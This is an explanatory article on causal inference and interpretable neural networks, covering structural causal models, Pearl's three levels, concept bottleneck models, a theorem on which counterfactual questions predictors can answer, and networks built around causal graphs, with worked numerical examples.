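# Causal inference, interpretable neural networks and causal reasoning in language models

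## Basic ideas of causal models and interpretable networks

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies the effects of actions, such as what a drug does to the people who take it or how a higher interest rate changes spending. Neural networks mostly learn whatever correlations exist in a large set of examples instead. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs match the examples. This makes the network a good predictor, but people who inspect the numbers can rarely tell why it gave a particular answer.

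Some researchers hope that causal inference can help explain a neural network's predictions. If engineers organised a network around causes and effects, a user could ask what it would have predicted had something been different, and the answer would show what the prediction depended on. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates the idea with a network that rates photographs of faces for attractiveness. If the rating would have gone up had the person smiled, smiling evidently matters to the prediction, and the user can judge whether it should.

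It is an open question whether this makes predictions easier to understand. It is even less clear that the idea applies to language models, which learn by predicting text and usually have no causes and effects specified in their design.

### Structural causal models

The standard formalism is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed from the 1990s on. It is a set of variables with a function for each one, and the function computes the variable from its direct causes and some unobserved noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write the model as ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. V holds the variables under study, U the noise, F the functions and P(U) the probabilities of the different noise values. Each variable V_i gets its value by the rule

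v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i stands for the values of its direct causes, also known as its parents. All the randomness sits in U. Once the noise has its values, the functions settle everything else.

The arrow in that rule points only from cause to effect. For example, air pressure moves the needle of a barometer, but pushing the needle by hand does not change the air pressure. An ordinary equation linking the two would not show this difference, because it holds in both directions.

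A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The graph contains less information than the full model because it shows which variables enter each function but not the functions themselves.

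An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X from outside by replacing its function with the constant x. The noise and all the other functions stay the same. In the graph, the arrows into X disappear because X no longer depends on its usual causes. A randomised trial does this physically by assigning the drug with a coin flip, so that the patient's health and the doctor's judgement don't affect who gets it.

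A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Computing it takes more than an intervention, because what actually happened is evidence about the noise in that case. One keeps the noise values that fit the observed facts, changes X, and runs the functions again.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, nicknamed seeing, doing and imagining. The example questions below come from Bareinboim and colleagues, and the requirements for the upper two levels largely follow a short note titled *3 layer causal hierarchy*.

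| Level | Notation | Example | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(y \| x) | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? | Observational data, meaning records of a system that nobody intervened on |
| Doing | P(y \| do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | An experiment, or observational data plus causal assumptions |
| Imagining | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | The functions themselves, or some of their properties |

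The last expression is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Bareinboim and colleagues list supervised learning, the usual way of training a network to predict labels, under seeing. They put reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and observes the consequences, under doing.

A small example with invented numbers shows how far apart seeing and doing can be. Let Z record whether a person exercises, X whether they take a vitamin pill, and Y whether they are in good health a year later. Half the population exercises, so Z is a fair coin. Exercisers take the pill with probability 0.8, everyone else with probability 0.2. The chance of good health is

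P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.6Z + 0.1X

Exercise is a confounder because it affects both whether people take the pill and whether they are in good health. Suppose a researcher only looks at the records. Of the people who take the pill, 80 per cent exercise, so their chance of good health is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.68. Of those who don't take it, only 20 per cent exercise, so their chance is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22. Seeing X = 1 instead of X = 0 therefore raises the probability of good health by 0.46.

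Suppose instead that someone gives everybody the pill. This doesn't change who exercises, so the share of exercisers stays at one half and the chance of good health is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.50. If nobody gets the pill, it is 0.40. Setting X therefore raises the probability by only 0.10, and the other 0.36 of the 0.46 difference in the records comes from exercise. A network trained on the records to predict health from pill-taking would learn 0.68 for people who take the pill and 0.22 for people who don't. Those predictions are correct, but the difference between them overstates the pill's effect.

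If the records include exercise, and the researcher knows the graph, there is a way back from seeing to doing. One computes the chance of good health separately for exercisers and non-exercisers and then averages the two using their shares of the whole population:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The effect is then identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. If nobody had recorded exercise, the researcher would have only the 0.68 and the 0.22, which are equally consistent with the pill causing the entire difference. More records of the same kind would not help. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three frameworks for such problems, notes more generally that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those needed to analyze correlations.

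Imagining a counterfactual requires a function, but the formula above gives only probabilities. Suppose a woman did not exercise, did not take the pill, and was in poor health a year later, and we want to know whether the pill would have kept her healthy. We can represent her luck as a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and assume she stays healthy when U is below 0.1 + 0.6Z + 0.1X. Since she was unhealthy without the pill, U must have been at least 0.1. The pill would have raised her threshold to 0.2, so it would have helped only if U was between 0.1 and 0.2. The probability of that is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

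But we could equally assume that her luck with the pill and her luck without it are independent. In that case, we can't infer anything from her poor health about how she would have done with the pill, and the answer is 0.2. We can't distinguish the two versions by observing these three variables or experimenting on them. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, some questions at a higher level can't be answered with data from a lower level alone.

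In the pill example, confounding exaggerates a real benefit, but it can also make a harmful treatment look good. In a medical example from the same work, a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and doctors mostly give a drug to patients with hypertension, which only resistant patients develop. Survival is 74 per cent among treated patients and 32 per cent among untreated patients. Yet survival would be 25 per cent if everyone got the drug and 40 per cent if nobody did, because the drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest. The counterfactual calculation shows that only about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug, so the doctors cannot be blamed for withholding a life-saving treatment.

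### Networks that people can read

A neural network is a collection of functions that compute variables from other variables, so in a trivial sense it is a structural causal model with every function written down. Anyone with access to the network can change an internal number and recompute the output. But in an ordinary network, an internal number seldom corresponds to anything a person would think to ask about.

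There are two broad ways to make a neural network's predictions understandable. A post-hoc explanation, such as a map of the pixels that most influenced a decision, comes from a separate analysis of the finished network. An inherently interpretable network is designed so that people can read the computation behind a prediction directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for building inherently interpretable networks wherever the stakes are high, on the grounds that explaining black boxes tends to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm.

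*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun et al., 2025) shares the concern that post-hoc methods, though flexible enough to apply to existing networks, often fail to capture how a network actually processes its input. It also warns that a readable structure is not necessarily meaningful, because without further constraints the quantities it displays may encode spurious correlations.

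The concept bottleneck model is the most important design for what follows. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on knee x-rays. One network, g, takes the x-ray and predicts ten findings that radiologists have names for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second, much smaller network, f, predicts the severity grade of the arthritis from those ten numbers. The whole prediction is f(g(x)), so the image can affect the grade only through the predicted findings. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can overwrite that number and get a new grade.

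Training such a model takes extra work, because experts must mark the findings as well as the grade in the training examples. On the knee data, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. In naming bird species from photographs, however, the best bottleneck model got 19.9 per cent wrong and the ordinary network 17.5 per cent, so the bottleneck's effect on accuracy seems to depend on the task.

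When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the predicted findings with the values radiologists had recorded, the error on the knee task fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They also trained a linear readout to recover the findings from inside an ordinary network that had already been trained. Its error on the findings was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate readout, it would be unclear how to change one finding inside an ordinary network without disturbing others.

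In a control experiment, the researchers trained a bottleneck model that put heavy weight on predicting the grade correctly and very little on predicting the findings correctly. Replacing its predicted findings with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. So such a model does not necessarily use a unit labelled "bone spur" as a measure of bone spurs. The architecture allows users to correct the findings, but whether a correction is meaningful depends on how closely training has tied the unit to its label.

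### Language models and the word "causal"

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". Next-token prediction means training a network on an enormous body of text to make these predictions well. To generate text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and its continuation is the response. Most current systems, including GPT, Claude and Llama, use a design that Jurafsky and Martin call a decoder, usually built as a transformer. In a decoder-only transformer, each position in the text uses an operation called attention to collect information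 only from itself and earlier positions.

The word "causal" in "causal attention" and "causal language models" has created a fair amount of confusion. It refers only to the built-in assumption that future inputs should not affect past ones, as a footnote in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) explains. Models enforce this assumption with a mask. *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future* (2026) gives the usual formula, which adds minus infinity to the score of every later position so that its weight in the attention average becomes zero. A model trained on random letters would still be "causal" in this sense.

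To some extent, people have already built language models with a readable bottleneck. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, whose bottleneck contains over a hundred thousand concepts, far more than earlier designs of this type. Language is an awkward case because it has no textbook list of concepts, as radiology does, and any list will leave something out. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, describes one remedy, which is to add an unlabelled pathway beside the concepts and train the network to keep concept information out of it. This precaution is necessary because, as Koh and colleagues had pointed out, if the side path also carries information about a concept, changing the labelled unit no longer changes that concept alone.

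A plain bottleneck has no arrows between its concepts, so even a long list of them is not a causal graph. If a user asks what the grade would have been without the bone spur, the model changes the number for the bone spur and holds the other nine fixed, even if a real spur would have affected some of them.

### Design, knowledge and the effects of prompts

Researchers use the word "causal" about neural networks in at least three senses, not counting the causal attention mask, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

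The causal structure of a network's design describes how its parts feed into each other. The knee model is built so that the findings determine the grade, but this does not mean that the findings cause arthritis. Koh and colleagues state explicitly that they intervene on a predicted concept inside the model, not on the concept in reality. They give the example of swelling, which might correlate strongly with arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's estimate of swelling could then improve the predicted grade, even though making a patient's knee swell would not give them arthritis.

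A model may have causal knowledge of the world even if its design includes no causal graph. The test is whether it answers questions about causes and effects correctly. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes two sources of such answers. One is empirical knowledge, such as the fact that touching a hot stove burns. The other is what Jin calls pure causal reasoning, which means drawing valid conclusions from stated premises, whatever the variables stand for. A language model could easily learn the fact about stoves from its training text and still be very poor at pure causal reasoning.

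Researchers can also study the causal effect of a prompt on a response, treating the model as the object of an experiment. The treatment, or what the experimenter changes, is some feature of the prompt. Jin takes this approach to arithmetic problems, measuring how the wording, the numbers and the operations each affect a model's answer. Confounding is a danger here too. Suppose that users who mention being doctors get longer replies from a chatbot. Doctors may also ask harder questions, so difficulty could be a confounder, like exercise in the vitamin pill example. An experimenter can avoid this problem by sending the same questions many times with and without the mention, and comparing the replies. This method doesn't depend on whether the chatbot's medical facts are correct.

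## Theorems on which what-if questions a predictor can answer

A predictor trained on observational data can answer a what-if question only if the answer is identifiable. The most general result on this is the causal hierarchy theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level of the hierarchy are almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level. Hwang and colleagues later worked out a related result for neural networks. The prospects for answering what-if questions are somewhat better there, because engineers can choose what a predictor takes as input.

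### The causal hierarchy theorem

Many different structural causal models can produce exactly the same probabilities at the level of seeing. If those models also all gave the same probabilities under interventions, we could answer every question about doing from observational data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues call this a collapse of the higher level (doing) into the lower one (seeing). They prove that, for a given set of variables, the models in which any such collapse occurs have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

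Observational records never determine the effects of every possible intervention. If some variables in a model affect others, one can build a second model that produces the same records, but in which a single unobserved cause drives all the variables and none affects another. If no variables in the original model affect each other, one can add an influence between them without changing the records. In both cases, the two models predict different results for some intervention.

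Even perfect experiments cannot always determine what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. In one of the examples that Bareinboim and colleagues give, half of all patients receive a treatment, half survive, and survival is unrelated to treatment. A randomised trial confirms that the survival rate is one half with or without the treatment. The records and trial results would be the same whether the treatment does nothing or saves half of the patients and kills the other half. But a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway in the first case, and would certainly have survived without it in the second.

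The "almost" in the theorem covers some exceptions at this upper step. Suppose X is a coin flip and Y copies X. Experiments then show that Y always equals the value we give X. Individuals therefore cannot differ in how Y responds to X, so the experiments also determine the counterfactuals.

The proof assumes finitely many variables with finitely many values, and no causal loops. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) extends the result to infinitely many variables, using topology to define precisely in what sense collapses are negligible. Neither version implies that the exceptions are rare in practice, because real systems aren't drawn from a smooth distribution. Engineers often build deterministic devices, and a trained neural network is often deterministic too, at least in the step from its input to its output.

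The theorem concerns inference without a causal model, so it does not rule out causal conclusions altogether. In the vitamin pill example, we got from seeing to doing by adding a causal graph to the records. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine that takes a query, some data and a model that captures part of what we know about the system.

### A definition of causal interpretability

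Hwang and colleagues model prediction in three steps. First, features of a person, such as whether they smile, influence each other according to a structural causal model. The features and unobserved noise then produce a photograph X. Finally, a predictor computes a label Ŷ. A black-box predictor uses the pixels, while a concept-based predictor uses V, the set of all labelled features.

The question "what would the prediction have been for this photograph, had the features W had the values w′?" is written

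P(Ŷ_w′ | x)

A class of models Ω′ is causally interpretable with respect to a question Q if

Q(M₁) = Q(M₂) for all M₁ and M₂ in Ω′ with P₁(V, X, Ŷ) = P₂(V, X, Ŷ)

The records can answer the question only if any two members that produce the same records of features, photographs and predictions also give the same answer. Otherwise, a user cannot tell from the records which answer to believe.

Each M in this definition includes both the world and the predictor, so two members can disagree because their predictors work differently or because faces work differently in their worlds.

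A predictor can be causally interpretable in this sense even if nobody can understand the computation that leads from its features to its label. A predictor that ignores its input and labels everyone attractive is also causally interpretable with respect to every question, since its prediction would never have been different.

### Predictors that agree on all data and disagree about a smile

Hwang and colleagues use a running example with three features: smiling (S), high cheekbones (C) and gender (F). In their made-up population, 60 per cent of people smile. Of those who smile, 60 per cent have cheekbones that look high, compared with 30 per cent of those who don't. Gender is correlated with smiling, but smiling does not affect gender. The predictor is given a photograph of a smiling man with high cheekbones and labels him attractive. The what-if question is whether it would still have labelled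 him attractive if he had not smiled.

Suppose first that the predictor is a black box. An unobserved factor, such as a good mood, determines whether a person smiles and also shows around the eyes in the photograph. One network uses only the mouth to predict whether a person is attractive, and another uses only the eyes. People in this population smile exactly when they are in a good mood, so the two networks give every photograph the same label and are equally accurate. But an intervention on smiling changes the mouth without changing the mood, so the eyes stay the same. If the man had not smiled, the mouth network would have labelled him attractive with probability 0, and the eye network with probability 1.

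This is not a freak case. Hwang and colleagues prove that the class of black-box predictors is never causally interpretable, whatever the causal graph of the features and whichever of them the question changes. In slightly rearranged form, their proof splits the answer into two factors:

P(ŷ_w′ | x) = Σ_x′ P(ŷ_x′) P(X_w′ = x′ | x)

The sum runs over all the photographs x′ that might have resulted from the change. P(ŷ_x′) is the network's response to x′, and P(X_w′ = x′ | x) is the probability that we would have got x′. Every feature affects the photograph, so the photograph is a descendant of whatever the question changes. Observational data don't determine how the photograph would have turned out.

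Even when a predictor uses concepts instead of pixels, we may need more than the predictor to work out how it would label the man if he weren't smiling. Suppose it labels people attractive if they smile, have high cheekbones, or both. Without the smile, the man's label depends entirely on his cheekbones. But smiling raises the cheekbones, so we need to know how they would have looked had he not smiled.

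One possibility is that how high a person's cheekbones look when smiling is independent of how high they look when not smiling. The man's high cheekbones in the photograph are then no evidence of how they would have looked without the smile, so the probability that they would have looked high is 0.3, as it is for non-smilers generally. The predictor would still have called him attractive with probability 0.3.

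Another possibility is that 60 per cent of people have a suitable bone structure. Their cheekbones always look high when they smile and look high half of the time when they don't, while nobody else's ever do. This gives the same records, because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But now the photograph is informative. The man must have the right bone structure, so the probability is 0.5. (An early technical report by Hwang and colleagues printed 0.2 where the stated parameters give 0.3, and the published version has the correct figure.)

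Other answers are also possible. If smiling and cheekbones have no unobserved common cause, the records are consistent with any answer from 0 to 0.5. The predictor uses the same rule to turn features into a label in every case, so the answers differ only because the assumed causal relations between facial features differ.

Changing one number and holding the others fixed, as users of the knee model do, doesn't resolve this. With smiling set to zero and the cheekbones left high, the predictor still classifies the man as attractive, but if he hadn't been smiling, his cheekbones might have been different too.

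### Which features a predictor may use

The remedy that Hwang and colleagues propose is to leave some features out. Let T be the set of features that the predictor uses, and ND(W) the features that are not descendants of anything in W. Their main theorem is that the class of predictors using T is causally interpretable with respect to a question about W if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

So the predictor may use the features that the question changes, and any features that the change cannot affect.

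This condition is sufficient because, after the change, the features in W have the values that the question gives them, and their non-descendants keep their actual values. We therefore know every input the predictor would have received, and the records show how it responds to such inputs. The condition is also necessary because of the cheekbone problem. If a predictor uses a descendant of W, that descendant might have taken a different value after the change, and there will be two models that match on the records but give different values for it.

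In the face example, a predictor for the smiling question may use smiling and gender but not cheekbones. Suppose it labels people attractive if they smile or are women. Had the man not smiled, he would still have been a man, so the label would have been "not attractive". Hwang and colleagues check this in two worlds. Gender and smiling share an unobserved cause in both, but the functions that produce them differ between the worlds. The answer is the same because smiling does not affect gender in either.

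Often a user will want answers to several questions, about changes to W₁, W₂ and so on. There is then a unique largest set of features that the predictor may use:

(W₁ ∪ ND(W₁)) ∩ (W₂ ∪ ND(W₂)) ∩ …

The reason is that the condition can be checked one feature at a time. Whether cheekbones are allowed, for example, doesn't depend on which other features the predictor uses. Engineers can therefore keep every feature that passes for all of the questions, and any other permitted set is a subset of this one. They also need only part of the causal graph. To answer the question about smiling, they need to know what smiling affects, but not how gender, age and hair colour affect each other.

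When the condition holds, a simple formula gives the answer:

P(Ŷ_w′ | x) = Σ_t P(Ŷ | w′ ∩ T, t \ W) P(t | x)

Here t stands for the possible values of the features in T, w′ ∩ T for the new values of the changed features that the predictor uses, and t \ W for the values of the other features in T. To apply the formula, one estimates the features from the photograph, overwrites the ones that the question changes, and looks up the prediction. As an invented example, suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a photograph showing a man and 0.1 to it showing a woman, and the predictor labels non-smiling men attractive with probability 0.3 and non-smiling women with probability 0.5. If the person had not smiled, the probability of the label "attractive" would have been 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32.

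Users of any concept bottleneck model can do the same overwriting. The theorem identifies when the result also answers the causal question. The formula also requires the new combination of features to occur in the data, although this requirement is unstated. If the records included no men with neutral expressions, no one could learn from them how the predictor treats such men.

### The price in accuracy

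Leaving out features can make a predictor less accurate. Hwang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the features a predictor uses and the questions it can answer. If a predictor uses more features, the set of questions it can answer stays the same or shrinks. If users want answers to more questions, the largest permitted set of features stays the same or shrinks. Both results follow from the condition on T, because each additional feature might be a descendant and each additional question adds another test to pass.

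With three features, there are seven combinations that a question could change. A predictor that uses smiling and gender can answer all seven questions. Adding cheekbones reduces this to five, because questions that change smiling but not cheekbones drop out. The predictor can still answer what would have happened had the man neither smiled nor had high cheekbones, because that question fixes the cheekbones too. (Hwang and colleagues also count five, but their list has smiling with gender where the theorem requires smiling with cheekbones.)

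The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the task, and the theorem does not quantify it. If cheekbones added nothing to the prediction once smiling and gender were known, leaving them out would not reduce accuracy. But if the descendants carried most of the information, as symptoms often do in a diagnosis, a predictor without them might be useless.

Hwang and colleagues measured the trade-off on BarMNIST, a dataset they made so that they would know the true functions. It has 60,000 images of coloured handwritten digits, some with a bar at the top. Each digit is classed as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). This class is correlated with the colour and affects whether there is a bar, which appears over about 86 per cent of the high digits and 6 per cent of the low ones. The class and the colour are each coded as 0 or 1. The label is 1 if there is a bar or if the two codes differ, and it is then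 flipped at random 10 per cent of the time.

The researchers trained four predictors on different sets of features. The table shows the highest accuracy each set allows, calculated from the published functions, and the questions each predictor can answer according to the theorem.

| Features used | Highest possible accuracy | "Had the digit been different?" | "Had the colour been different?" |
|---|---|---|---|
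| Bar, digit, colour | 90% | No | Yes |
| Digit, colour | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| Bar, digit | 73% | No | Yes |
| Digit | 69% | Yes | Yes |

Among the trained networks, too, the one with all three features was the most accurate and the one with only the digit was the least. For the question about the digit, the two predictors that don't use the bar gave correct estimates, but the most accurate predictor had a large error. For the question about colour, all four were correct, since colour doesn't affect the other features. A further test, in which the bar affected the colour and the network had to predict the digit, had a similar result. A predictor that used only the bar gave correct answers about changing the bar, but one that also used the colour did not.

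In this dataset, a predictor that can answer what-if questions about the digit loses at least about five percentage points of accuracy. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how wrong the answers would otherwise be. For example, an image might show a 7 with a bar above it, in the colour that has the same code as the low digits. Had the digit been low, the label would have depended on the bar. The bar would have been there less than 1 per cent of the time, so the prediction would almost always have been 0. A user who changes the digit to a low one in the three-feature predictor but leaves the bar in place will wrongly conclude that the label would still have been 1.

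But a more careful user could have worked out an approximate answer. If nothing unobserved affects both the digit and the bar, the records alone imply that the bar would have remained in at most 6.5 per cent of such cases. A predictor that uses the bar can't give an exact answer, but "almost certainly 0" would satisfy most people. The definition of causal interpretability is all-or-nothing, so it puts this question in the same category as the one about the man's cheekbones, even though the answer to that one could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

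The other experiment used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, including attractiveness. Hwang and colleagues assumed that smiling affects the cheekbones and whether the mouth is open, so their predictor used only smiling and gender. They compared it with one that also used cheekbones and another that used cheekbones and the open mouth. When they used each predictor to estimate how attractive a person would have been had they smiled, their own consistently gave a higher attractiveness, while the other two often gave no increase. The researchers note that the consistent increase agrees with common sense.

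This is weak evidence that the answers are correct. Nobody knows the true functions behind celebrity faces, so the answers can't be checked. The predictor's final step was also linear, meaning it added up weighted features. If smiling has a positive weight and gender stays fixed, the score must go up for everyone who wasn't already smiling. The consistency therefore comes from the design and would have appeared even if smiling made some people less attractive. CelebA shows that the method runs on real photographs, but the support for the theorem comes from the proof and from BarMNIST.

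### Labels and causal knowledge

To apply the theorem, engineers need labelled features and must know which features are descendants of which. Both requirements are harder to meet than the face example suggests.

The theory assumes that the predictor receives the true features, but a real network has to estimate them from the image. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in these estimates carry over into the counterfactual answers. A unit named "smiling" could also pick up some information about cheekbones during training, which may be a worse problem than random error. The control experiment by Koh and colleagues showed that a unit's name does not guarantee its meaning, and the risk is greater if, as in these experiments, the network learns to estimate the features and predict the label at the same time. The predictor would then be using a forbidden descendant that no one put on the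 list.

Engineers need to know which features are descendants, but they don't need the full graph, which is a real advantage. For faces, common sense may be enough, although smiling also narrows the eyes and deepens wrinkles, which could cause errors in a predictor that uses apparent age. In medicine, researchers are often still trying to find out what a condition affects. Observational data can't generally establish which features are descendants, for the reasons behind the causal hierarchy theorem. If the engineers wrongly believe that a feature is not a descendant, the formula will still produce a precise number, and the records may not show that it is wrong.

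### What changes for someone who can run the network

The impossibility results concern whole classes of predictors, judged only by records of what they did. The owner of a particular network can also alter a photograph, feed it to the network and look at the output. On a conference poster, Hwang and colleagues wrote that standard models "cannot answer their own counterfactual" questions, which is too strong for an owner with access to the network.

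The formula for black boxes separates what the owner can find out from what they can't. They can measure P(ŷ_x′), the network's response to an altered photograph, as often as they like. If the network is deterministic, experiments settle every counterfactual about how it turns inputs into outputs, as they do for the variable that copies a coin flip. No number of ordinary photographs could distinguish the mouth network from the eye network, but the owner can do it with one photograph edited so that the mouth is neutral and the eyes stay the same.

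The owner can't run the network to measure P(X_w′ = x′ | x), the probability that we would have got a given altered photograph if W had been w′. Pan and Bareinboim prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) that photographs and their labels almost never determine this probability, even when the causal graph is known. One of their examples is a collection of portraits in which most of the older people are men. Software that has learned this correlation may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her look older. Even if it leaves her gender alone, it can't work out from the data exactly how grey her hair should be. Pan and Bareinboim therefore settle for a weaker guarantee that, among the features the user cares about, the edited image preserves those that should stay the same.

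So an owner who edits a photograph with image-generation software and runs the network on the result learns how the network responds to that picture. Whether the picture shows what this person would have looked like depends on the software. In the concept-based example, access to the predictor doesn't help, since we already knew its full rule and the answers 0.3 and 0.5 differed because of the man's face.

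Some questions about a network can be answered without a full counterfactual. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani et al., 2025) proposes a post-hoc method that learns a causal graph linking readable features to a black box's predictions. The method allows for unobserved confounders among the features and is meant to separate features that influence the predictions from those that are only correlated with them. This is a more modest goal than determining what the prediction would have been for a particular person.

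How much the impossibility matters therefore depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans. An auditor who suspects that the network relies on applicants' postcodes can change the postcode in a few thousand applications, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decisions change. The theorems don't rule out this test. It is harder to tell a rejected applicant whether she would have got the loan with a higher salary, because a higher salary would probably have changed her savings and debts too. The bank can run its network on any version of her application, but it still has to decide which version would have been true if she had earned more.

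## Experiments with networks built around a causal graph

Hwang and colleagues exclude any feature that the change might affect from the predictor. Other researchers keep such features and build a causal graph into the network, so that changing a loan applicant's salary, for example, also changes her predicted savings. These networks always give an answer about the effect of a change. In experiments so far, they predict about as well as ordinary networks, but there is much less evidence from those experiments that their answers about changes are correct.

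### One change in two designs

A common test case is Asia, a small made-up model of lung disease with eight yes-or-no variables. Smoking can cause bronchitis and lung cancer, and a visit to Asia can cause tuberculosis. Another variable records whether the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. This variable affects the chest x-ray and, together with bronchitis, whether the patient is short of breath.

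Suppose a network has inferred from a patient's records that she doesn't smoke and has none of the three diseases. It predicts whether she is short of breath, and a user asks what the prediction would be if she smoked.

A plain concept bottleneck model predicts breathlessness directly from the other seven variables, with no links among them. If a user changes smoking to "yes", the diseases therefore stay at "no". In Asia, smoking affects breathing only through the diseases, so if the final step has learned Asia's published probabilities, the chance of breathlessness stays at 0.1.

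A network built around a causal graph computes causes before their effects. Setting smoking to "yes" raises the probability of bronchitis to 0.6 and of lung cancer to 0.1. The probability of breathlessness is then 0.81 with bronchitis and 0.16 without it, so its overall predicted probability is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.55.

This is the right answer for a smoker about whom we know only that she has no tuberculosis. For this woman, whose good health suggests some resistance to bronchitis, the records can't determine the exact counterfactual, because bronchitis is a descendant of smoking. The network gives a single number anyway, because its design and training selected one of the many possible sets of functions.

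### Finding the graph

The most thoroughly documented design of this kind is in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that a flat list of concepts can mislead people. For example, if "cough" and "smoker" both feed directly into a diagnosis of lung cancer, a reader might conclude that treating the cough would reduce the risk of cancer.

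Experts can supply the graph, but the researchers also developed an automatic procedure. It begins with Greedy Equivalence Search, an algorithm that looks for causal links in observational data. The algorithm starts with no links, adds the ones that most improve a score for how well the graph fits the data, and then removes links when that improves the score. Often the data fit an arrow in either direction equally well, and the algorithm leaves those links undirected.

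The procedure then uses a language model to direct or delete each undirected link. The prompt gives the names and descriptions of the two variables and offers three answers: changing the first changes the second, changing the second changes the first, or neither. If the model answers "neither", the procedure deletes the link. To add background text to the prompt, the procedure searches the web and a collection of research abstracts, cuts the results into short passages, and includes the five that best match the question. It runs every question through the model ten times and uses the most frequent answer.

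De Felice and colleagues tested the procedure on five models whose true graphs are known, using 10,000 simulated cases from each. An error is a missing, extra or wrongly directed arrow.

| Model | Subject | Variables | True arrows | Errors in a flat list | Errors after the algorithm | Errors after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Lung disease | 8 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs | Proteins in human cells | 11 | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
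| Insurance | Car insurance risks | 27 | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm | Patient monitoring | 37 | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder | Summer hail in Colorado | 56 | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The flat list is a weak baseline. On the Asia network, it has seven arrows into breathlessness, five of them wrong, and it omits six of the true arrows. The comparison with the algorithm alone is more informative, and in that comparison the language model made a large difference only on Sachs.

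The language model left 12 errors on Sachs without background text and 7 with it. But for Sachs, the researchers took this text from their own collection of documents instead of a web search, and the collection apparently included the paper the graph comes from. The procedure can evidently use published knowledge, which is valuable in practice, but this doesn't show that it could discover causes nobody has written about. Replacing the language model with the newer GPT-5 reduced the errors on Sachs to about 3 and made little difference elsewhere.

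The algorithm also matters because the language model did very badly without it. When the researchers asked it about every pair of variables with no background text, it was wrong about all 351 pairs in Insurance and 543 of the 666 in Alarm. Random guessing would have produced about 117 and 222 errors. Much stronger language models now exist, so these results are probably out of date.

The procedure also needs plenty of data. With 100 cases instead of 10,000, the errors on Hailfinder rose from 22 to 56. It assumes there are no unobserved confounders, and the researchers leave handling them to future work.

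### Computing a concept from its parents

Once the graph is in place, an encoder turns the input x into a separate vector of numbers U_i for each concept. These vectors play the role that noise plays in a structural causal model. A small network r_i turns the vector into weights, and the concept's value is a weighted sum of its parents' values:

V_i = Σ_j θ_ij V_j, with θ_i = r_i(U_i)

The sum runs over the parents of concept i, and a further function turns the result into a probability. The network computes concepts without parents directly from their vectors. For breathlessness in the Asia graph, the sum has one term for bronchitis and one for "tuberculosis or lung cancer", and a user can read both weights. The sum has no term for the x-ray result, because it isn't a cause of breathlessness.

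Because the weights differ from one patient to the next, simple sums can approximate complicated functions, much as short straight lines can trace a curve.

Training adjusts the encoder and the weight networks together to maximize the probability of each concept's correct value given its parents. The concepts account for 80 per cent of the training objective and the final label for the other 20. During training, the researchers also replace predicted concepts with true ones, with probability 0.25, so that the network learns to respond to corrections.

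This requires a list of concepts and a label for each concept in every training example. For a set of chest x-rays that had neither, De Felice and colleagues asked GPT-4o to propose concepts and used a model trained on x-rays and text to judge which of them each image showed. This saves radiologists' time, but no radiologist has confirmed the labels. The discovery algorithm also can't correct a poor choice of concepts, since it only looks for arrows between the variables it is given.

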